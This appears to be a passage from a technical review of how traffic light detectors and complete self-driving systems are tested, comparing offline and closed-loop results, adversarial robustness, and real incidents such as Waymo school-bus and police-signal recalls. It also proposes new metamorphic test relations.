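The team's earlier road tests help to explain the difference. For *TLD-READY*, Polley and colleagues drove through the same city with a detector and no map. The detector almost always got the colour right but reported many traffic lights that did not exist, especially where there were none in view. Its mAP on labelled images from these drives was 0.28, and training on images from the city raised this to 0.959. Checking detections against a map can remove most of the false ones without further training, because they rarely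 appear where the map has a light.

A drive of 230 minutes cannot show that dangerous errors are rare. Even with no interventions in that time, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one every 77 minutes, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval if interventions occur at random. The drive also covered only one city in ordinary traffic and did not test the altered conditions that metamorphic testers study.

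### When the detector is misled on purpose

In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) tested ATLAS under harder conditions. They interfered with the detector to make it report a red light as green while the car drove itself on a closed test site. The interference had worked well against single detectors but was much less effective against the full system.

Each layer of protection stopped a different error. When the detector reported lights that did not exist, ATLAS filtered them out. When the detector missed a real light, the light's state became unknown, which the car treats as red. At junctions with two lights for the same movement, an error about one of them did not affect the decision, because the other light gave the right state.

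With only one light, the car still failed in some runs, in three ways:

- It passed a red light without slowing down.
- It switched repeatedly between holding its speed and braking fully, as the reported state alternated between red and green.
- It recognised the red light only at very close range and stopped beyond the stop line, inside the junction.

The late stop shows why a correct final state is not enough. Even at 20 kilometres per hour, a car needs about 3 metres to stop, covering 1 metre during ATLAS's average delay and 2 metres under full braking at 8 metres per second squared. A system that identifies the state correctly only in the last 2 metres is therefore too late, but would still pass a test based only on its final answer.

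Pavlitska and colleagues describe these failures without giving a rate, so their study shows that the failures can happen but not how often. The deliberate interference affected one light and not its neighbour, which is when a second light helps most, whereas fog or glare can affect both at once. And since the most confident reading determines the result for the group, a confident but wrong reading of one light can override a correct but less confident reading of the other.

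### Small steering errors that add up

All of TigAug's measurements come from offline testing, in which the detector's output has no effect on the next image. In closed-loop testing, the output moves a real or simulated car, which changes what the camera records next. The main comparisons of the two methods used an obstacle detector and models that steer a car, but did not cover traffic lights.

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, tested three steering models in 90 simulated scenarios. Offline, a result was acceptable if the average steering error stayed below 2.5 degrees. In the closed loop, it was acceptable if the car stayed within about one metre of the centre of its lane. The researchers chose limits that roughly correspond. At 30 kilometres per hour, a car travels 22.5 metres in 2.7 seconds, and a heading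 that is 2.5 degrees off moves it sideways by

22.5 × sin 2.5° = 0.98 metres.

| Model | Both acceptable | Only offline acceptable | Only closed loop acceptable | Neither acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The two methods disagreed in 46, 63 and 60 per cent of the scenarios. In all but two of these cases, the offline test was more optimistic, because small errors in the same direction accumulate as the car drives. In one scenario the model was never more than 1 degree off, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as road type or weather, in which the offline test alone would be sufficient. None of the rules they found predicted agreement with more than 71 per cent accuracy.

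### Altered images in a real car

Simulator tests cannot show whether the same gap exists on a real road. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, studied this with a Volkswagen Passat on a public street. They altered sensor data in 72 ways, which they call perturbations (41 for camera images and 31 for lidar scans). The camera perturbations include rain, snow, blur, noise and colour changes, each at five strengths.

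The camera images went to a network that turns each one directly into a steering command. The lidar scans went to a modular system, in which one part finds obstacles and another plans a path around them. The tests had three stages:

1. Offline, the researchers altered a recording of 128 seconds and compared the output with the output for the unaltered recording.
2. On the car's own computers, they measured how long each effect took. A camera effect had to take less than 33 milliseconds per image to keep up with the camera.
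3. On the road, they altered the live sensor data while the car drove itself at 20 kilometres per hour.

The offline stage is a metamorphic test with a same-output relation, so the study shows how well violations of such a relation predict failures on the road. The second stage excluded several effects, including camera fog, which was too slow at an average of 288 milliseconds per image, so the road results for the camera model do not cover fog. A simpler fog effect for the lidar was fast enough to include, and the car collided at all three strengths of it.

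The camera model's offline and road results often differed. The offline error in the next table is the average squared difference in steering output over all five strengths.

| Effect | Offline error | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | unstable from the start, except at the lowest strength |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | completed the route at full strength |
| Histogram equalisation, which evens out brightness | 0.65 | completed the route at full strength, with very jerky steering |
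| Glass blur | 0.23 | turned too sharply and failed at three strengths |
| High-pass filter, which keeps mainly edges | 0.10 | collided at full strength, 96 per cent of the way along |

Across all the camera effects, the rank correlation between offline error and failure rate was 0.56, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Effects with larger offline errors thus tended to have higher failure rates, but not reliably. None of the five combinations of effect and strength that were worst offline was among the five worst on the road.

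The lack of overlap may partly be an artefact of the small number of road runs. There were only 119 in total, so most combinations were probably run only once, many tie for the highest failure rate, and the choice of the worst five is somewhat arbitrary. But the overlap was also small in a comparison without this problem. When Lambertenghi and colleagues ranked the effects by the largest steering error offline and by how jerkily the car steered on the road, only one effect was among the worst five in both rankings.

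The lidar system is closer in design to a traffic light system, since it also passes detections to a planner. Its correlation between lost detections and failures was only 0.40. Randomly removing lidar points reduced detections by about 26 per cent on average, yet the car completed the route even at the highest strength. Impulse noise reduced detections by less than 4 per cent, but the car failed at all three strengths. During the road tests, Lambertenghi and colleagues saw parked vehicles disappear and reappear between scans, and they suggest that even brief gaps can cause a collision or keep the planner from settling on a path.

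A vehicle can compensate for a missed traffic light more easily than for a missed parked car, because the map records that the light exists and the light's last known state usually remains valid for several seconds. No map lists the cars parked on a street that day. The lidar results are therefore a poor guide to the harm from a missed light, but they show that the timing of missed detections can matter more than their number.

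### Training on altered images, driving in real weather

Lambertenghi and colleagues also tested whether training on altered images helps in real adverse conditions, which Lu and colleagues did not test for traffic lights. They made one altered copy of each training image, choosing the effect and strength at random, and trained the steering model on both the originals and the copies. Then they drove the full route three times with each model in four real conditions.

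| Real condition | Runs completed, original model | Runs completed, retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | 1 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Both models completed all three runs in normal conditions, where the retrained one stayed about 14 per cent closer to the reference path. The difference in bad conditions is too large to be luck. Many of the synthetic effects were crude, and none imitated a wet road, yet training on these varied images apparently helped the model in real weather.

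This is the best evidence in favour of TigAug's retraining, but it comes from a different task, steering. The street was 450 metres long and had no intersections, so there were no traffic lights to recognise. A steering model can also use large features, such as the edge of the road and the row of parked cars, that stay visible through a few raindrops. A single drop may hide a traffic light 11 pixels wide, and training cannot teach a detector to recover a state that is not in the image.

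Two features of the experiment may have increased the benefit. The researchers trained and tested the model on the same street, although in different seasons. The retrained model also had about twice as many training images as the original, and the researchers did not compare it with a model that received the same amount of extra training on unaltered images. The retrained model drove slightly better even in normal conditions, so some of the gain may have come from the additional training.

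### Testing a whole approach to a junction

In a closed loop, a steering error pushes the car sideways, whereas a misread traffic light changes how long the car has to correct the mistake. Suppose a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour is 50 metres from the stop line when it misreads a green light as red. If it brakes evenly to stop at the line, it takes 7.2 seconds to get there. At 20 images per second, it gets 144 more chances to read the light, and it can keep reading the light after it stops.

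If the car wrongly reads a red light as green, it keeps its speed. With ATLAS's average delay and full braking, it needs about 15 metres to stop. That leaves only 2.5 seconds, or about 50 images, to correct this dangerous error, much less time than the car has to correct the harmless one.

Metamorphic tests can take this into account if they use a recording of the whole approach to a light instead of single images. In *Metamorphic testing harness for the Baidu Apollo perception-camera module*, Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2023) brightened one region of driving scenes and found that Apollo identified obstacles inconsistently, both in single images and in sequences. They did not test traffic lights, but the method would also work for them.

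For a traffic light system, the tester would add the same fog to every image of an approach and run both versions through the detector, the map matching and the memory. The state that reaches the planner should be the same for both, apart from a short delay after the light changes. For each false green, the tester would record how far the car was from the stop line when the error ended. At the gentle braking that Polley and colleagues recommend, a car needs 96 metres to stop from 50 kilometres per hour. A false green that ends at 60 metres therefore only makes the stop less comfortable, while one that lasts until 10 metres makes the car cross the line.

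Such a test is still offline, because the recording fixes the car's speed. It is valid only until the two versions would make the car drive differently. If the system reports red in clear weather and green in fog, the car would brake in one case and not in the other, but the recording shows only one of these approaches to the light. The tester needs a simulator or a closed track to find out what happens next.

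## Traffic light failures that altered images do not reveal

Even a test of a whole approach to a junction can reveal only failures that the source images or the transformations cause. TigAug's transformations do not add an object that resembles a traffic light, switch a lamp off or put a police officer in the road, and its labels do not link lights to lanes. Vehicles and research systems have had trouble with all three situations and with matching lights to lanes. Testing with fixed transformations also does not search for the worst case, so good results are no evidence that a detector would withstand deliberate interference.

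### Why cars have run red lights

In their introduction, Lu and colleagues cite an Uber test car that drove through a traffic light three seconds after it turned red, while a pedestrian was on the crossing. This happened in San Francisco in December 2016. They give no cause. Uber blamed the person at the wheel, but journalists who had seen internal documents reported in 2017 that the car was driving itself.

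In a much larger case, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, which needs human supervision, on 9 October 2025. Xinhua, in *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025), reported that the agency was reviewing 58 complaints and reports, including 14 crashes in which 23 people were hurt. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on red and collided with other vehicles.

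Some owners complained that the system misread traffic lights, and others that it did not stop fully at red ones. Misreading a light is a detection error. If the system reads a red light correctly but still fails to stop, the error is in planning. The published accounts do not establish which kind of error occurred in the six crashes. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (September 2026) described the inquiry as a preliminary evaluation, which can lead to a recall if NHTSA finds an unreasonable safety risk.

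The cause is clearer for some Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, whose flashing red lights also require traffic to stop. NHTSA opened an investigation after the media reported that one car had crossed in front of one of these buses from a side street. Topka, who heads the agency's defects office, later asked Waymo about 19 documented violations in Austin.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus drove on before the bus's lights had gone off, and links this to features that keep the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. Antipov (2026), in *Красные огни мигали, знак «Стоп» был поднят*, adds that a software update in August 2025 had changed how the system predicted other vehicles' movements, so that it sometimes identified the car as being in the bus's way. The fault therefore lay in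 prediction and planning, and a test of the detector alone would have missed it.

Most of the recorded violations came after Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars to determine whether the fix had worked. It is not yet known whether the later violations have the same cause as the earlier ones.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote human operator a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The operator wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop signs without hitting anyone.

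### The moon as a yellow light

In 2021, Tesla's Autopilot mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light and unexpectedly slowed a car at highway speed. Lu and colleagues do not explain why the detection network made this error, or why the rest of the system accepted a traffic light in that place.

The moon is about the right size to be mistaken for a traffic light. It is half a degree wide, or 11 pixels in a camera that spreads 60 degrees evenly over 1280 pixels. The average light in Bosch's training images is also 11 pixels wide. A lamp 30 centimetres across looks as wide as the moon from 34 metres away. The moon can also be yellow or orange when it is low.

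TigAug cannot set up a test for whether a detector mistakes other objects for traffic lights, because the only objects it adds are copies of real traffic lights. It did reveal a detector mistaking a car's tail light for a traffic light, but only because the car was already in the photograph.

A new relation could cover such objects. The following version is a proposal, not a published traffic light test:

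E{m[i], m[μ(i)]}, where μ inserts a moon into the sky.

The expected output is the same list of traffic lights as before, with no new entry. A tester could apply it in four steps:

1. Choose images with a patch of open sky, including many without traffic lights.
2. Draw a disc about 11 pixels wide in the sky, away from any traffic light, and vary its colour from white to orange.
3. Run the detector on both images. Any new box on the disc is a violation, whatever its state.
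4. Repeat the test with a pasted disc of plain sky, to check that the editing itself does not cause the detection.

Images without traffic lights are especially useful because the correct output is an empty list. An annotator only has to confirm that no light is visible, without drawing any bounding boxes.

Wang's insertion tool, MetaOD, would overlook this error because it leaves the added object out of the comparison.

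The same relation works for other round, bright objects, such as street lamps and shop signs, as long as people can tell that the object is not a traffic light. This may be hard on a small crop, where an orange disc without a housing could be a traffic light or something else, so the tester should show people the whole image.

Video makes the moon easier to recognise. If a car drives at 50 kilometres per hour towards a lamp 34 metres away, the lamp grows from 11 to 18 pixels in one second, while the moon stays at 11. A tester can insert the moon at a constant size throughout a sequence and check whether a system that uses several frames rejects it sooner than a single-frame detector.

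### The right colour for the wrong lane

A car can obey the wrong traffic light even when its detector reads every light correctly. Zou and colleagues used street images from the OpenLane-V2 dataset to measure the combined effect of reading errors and matching errors. They tested their own model and three methods that first find the lights and then work out which movement each one controls. The false-go rate is again the share of "stop" cases that a method reports as "go".

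| Method | How it links lights to movements | False-go | False-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLD-READY | compares the arrows on the lights | 30.2% | 1.2% |
| TopoPoint | predicts connections between lanes and lights | 52.3% | 1.0% |
| One-Stage | predicts connections between lanes and lights | 57.2% | 1.4% |
| Zou and colleagues' own model | predicts the answer for each movement directly | 13.7% | 4.2% |

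The benchmark counts a movement with no light of its own as "go". A method that finds a red light but fails to connect it to a lane can therefore report "go", which may explain why the first three methods' errors are so lopsided. If a vehicle treated missing information as red, many of these errors would become unnecessary stops.

These rates do not show how many errors come from matching alone. To find out, a tester could give each method the human labels for the lights instead of its own detections. Any remaining errors would come from the matching.

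The false-go rate should also be read alongside the false-stop rate. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a general-purpose model that Zou and colleagues tested without training it for the task, had a false-go rate of only 1.3 per cent. But it reported "stop" in 48.8 per cent of the "go" cases, and it never got all four movements right in the same image.

Matching can also fail when a system moves to a new car. In *TLD-READY*, Polley and colleagues used arrows painted on the road to decide which lights apply. A small model picked out the arrows for the car's own lane with 96 per cent accuracy on DriveU images, but its predictions were not good enough on the team's test drives in Karlsruhe. The model's inputs include the position and size of each arrow in the image, which depend on the camera.

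TigAug's tests cannot find errors in matching lights to lanes, because the detector's output does not include lanes. Testing a complete system with TigAug's colour change would not help much either, because the change recolours all the red and green lights at once. The next table shows a system that always reads the neighbouring lane's light by mistake.

| Edit | Own light | Neighbour's light | Correct answer | System's answer |
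|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | red | green | stop | go |
| Swap all colours | green | red | go | stop |
| Recolour only the neighbour's light | red | red | stop | stop |

After the full swap, the system's answer changes from "go" to "stop". The faulty system passes a comparison of the two outputs because the answer is supposed to flip. If the tester recolours only the neighbour's light, the answer should stay the same, but it changes, which reveals the fault.

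This third edit could become a separate relation, in which changing a light that does not apply to the car should not change the state for the car's lane. The tester would need to know which light applies. Zou and colleagues' benchmark contains this information for four movements, but LISA's and Bosch's labels do not.

### A steady light should keep its state

TigAug also cannot detect errors that only show across successive frames, because it treats every frame of LISA's video as a separate image. Zhao and colleagues list temporal consistency as a weakness of current benchmarks for road infrastructure in general.

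Some older evaluations were even less sensitive to such errors. Polley and colleagues describe one from 2010 that counted a light as correct if the system identified it correctly in at least one frame of a sequence. A detector could report green in 29 of 30 frames of a red light and still be counted as correct.

The second proposed relation uses the next frame of the video as the altered image:

s(t + 1) = s(t), if the light does not change between the frames.

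Here s(t) is the state the detector reports for one light in frame t. The box may move slightly as the car moves, but the state should stay the same. The images are unedited, so paste marks and artificial fog cannot cause false alarms. False alarms can still occur if a passing lorry hides the light or if boxes are matched incorrectly from one frame to the next.

The relation measures something different from accuracy, as these reports for ten frames of a red light show (R is red, G is green):

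| Reported states | Correct frames | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| R R R R G G R R R R | 8 | 2 |
| R R G R R R G R R R | 8 | 4 |
| G G G G G G G G G G | 0 | 0 |

The last detector repeats its error in every frame, which makes it the most dangerous detector but also the one that violates the metamorphic relation least often. Tests should therefore also compare the detector's output with the correct labels. A detector with more violations is not necessarily more dangerous, because a vote over recent frames corrects isolated errors more easily than errors that persist across consecutive frames.

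A tester can find some detector errors in unlabelled video without knowing when the light changed, because some sequences are impossible at any normal junction. For example, if a detector reports red, green and red in three consecutive frames, at least one report is wrong.

### Flashing signals and flickering lamps

Some traffic lights flash on purpose. In the United States, drivers must stop at a flashing red light but may then go when the way is clear, while at a steady red they must wait. A single image cannot show whether a light is flashing, and none of LISA's seven states describes a flashing light. A detector that reports "stop" has labeled the image correctly, but a car that acts on that state alone could wait indefinitely.

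A tester can make a flashing light from a recording of a steady one. LISA has about 16 frames per second, so leaving the lamp lit for eight frames and darkening it for the next eight gives one flash per second. The system should report "flashing red". Fan and colleagues' network uses three frames, which span only an eighth of a second at that rate, so it would need to cover a longer period to recognise the pattern.

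LED lamps can also flicker too fast for people to notice. None of the studies discussed here measures how often this makes a detector fail, but a simple calculation shows what could happen. Assume that a lamp pulses 120 times per second and is dark for half of each 8.3-millisecond cycle, and that the camera's exposure lasts 1 millisecond. The exposure falls entirely within the dark half with a probability of

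(4.17 − 1) / 8.33 = 0.38.

If the camera takes exactly 30 images per second, there are four pulses from one image to the next. Every image then captures the same point in the cycle, so a lamp that is dark in one image is dark in all of them. At 29.97 images per second, the captured point drifts through the cycle and takes 8.3 seconds to return to its start. The lamp would look dark for about 3.2 seconds of that time, slightly longer than the three-second memory in ATLAS.

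Real lamps may dim instead of going fully dark. A longer exposure also removes the problem, because an exposure of 5 milliseconds would always capture some light from this lamp.

Testers can use the steady-light relation to find flicker in recordings that contain it. In other recordings, they can darken the lamp in selected frames, using the calculation to choose realistic gaps. The detector may report "off" or nothing for those frames, but the complete system should keep its previous state if the gap is short.

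### Signals that have gone dark

A power cut turns off every lamp at a junction. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left traffic lights dark across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic. Waymo attributed the delays to a surge in the cars' requests for confirmation from remote staff, which suggests that the confirmation procedure contributed more to the delays than light detection did.

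Datasets differ in how they label traffic lights that are off. DriveU and Bosch's test images have a class for them. In a private dataset from Karlsruhe that Polley and colleagues also used, these lights have no labels, so a detector trained on it learns to treat them as background. LISA has no "off" class either. When a detector without this class returns an empty list, the light could be off, a lorry could be hiding it, or the detector may have missed it.

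TigAug changes a lamp's colour but never switches it off. A simple edit could do this by replacing the lit lamp with a copy of an unlit one from the same housing. A detector with an "off" class should then report "off" in the same box, and one without it should report nothing. If a detector still reports green, it is relying on the surroundings or on traces of the edit.

For the complete system, the correct answer depends on how long the lamp stays dark:

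| Time without light | Likely reason | Expected state |
|---|---|---|
| One or two frames | LED flicker | the previous colour |
| About half a second, repeatedly | flashing signal | flashing red or yellow |
| Many seconds, with all lamps dark | power cut | out of order |

The boundaries are not exact, since the flicker in the calculation above lasted more than three seconds. A second camera with a different frame rate could help, because it would record the lamp at other points in its cycle.

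A system that classifies a traffic light as "out of order" must also respond correctly. In California, drivers must treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop. A system that treats every unknown light as red would stop safely but might never continue.

### When a police officer overrides the light

When an officer directs traffic by hand at a junction, a car can read the light correctly and still take the wrong action. Waymo filed a recall over this problem in November 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer before something briefly blocked the officer from view.

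Jiemian's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), citing NHTSA's notice, reports that a car that had stopped for an officer's hand signal might not stay stopped. The recall covers 4,488 cars with software older than a 17 September update. Waymo completed the remedy on 6 November, before it filed the recall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) notes that a second recall, over closed freeway lanes, still had no permanent fix at the end of November.

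These accounts give no sign that the car misread a traffic light. They also do not make clear whether the software lost track of the officer, which would be a tracking failure, or still had the instruction stored and drove on anyway, which would be a planning failure.

A metamorphic test for this case has to check the car's decision as well as the detector's output:

| Scene | Detector's output | Car's decision |
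|---|---|---|
| Green light, no officer | green | go |
| Green light, officer signals stop | green | stop |
| Same scene, with a lorry hiding the officer for a second | green | stay stopped |

The detector should return the same state in all three scenes, so a test that checks only its output cannot reveal the failure. The scene in the last row most resembles Waymo's collision. A tester could make it from a real recording of an officer at a junction by pasting the lorry into a few frames. Inserting a convincing officer is harder because the arms have to move naturally from one frame to the next, so a simulator may be better for that.

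Some cases have no agreed answer to test against. Hogan asks in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer. Someone has to decide whose signals the car should obey before testers can write a metamorphic relation for this case.
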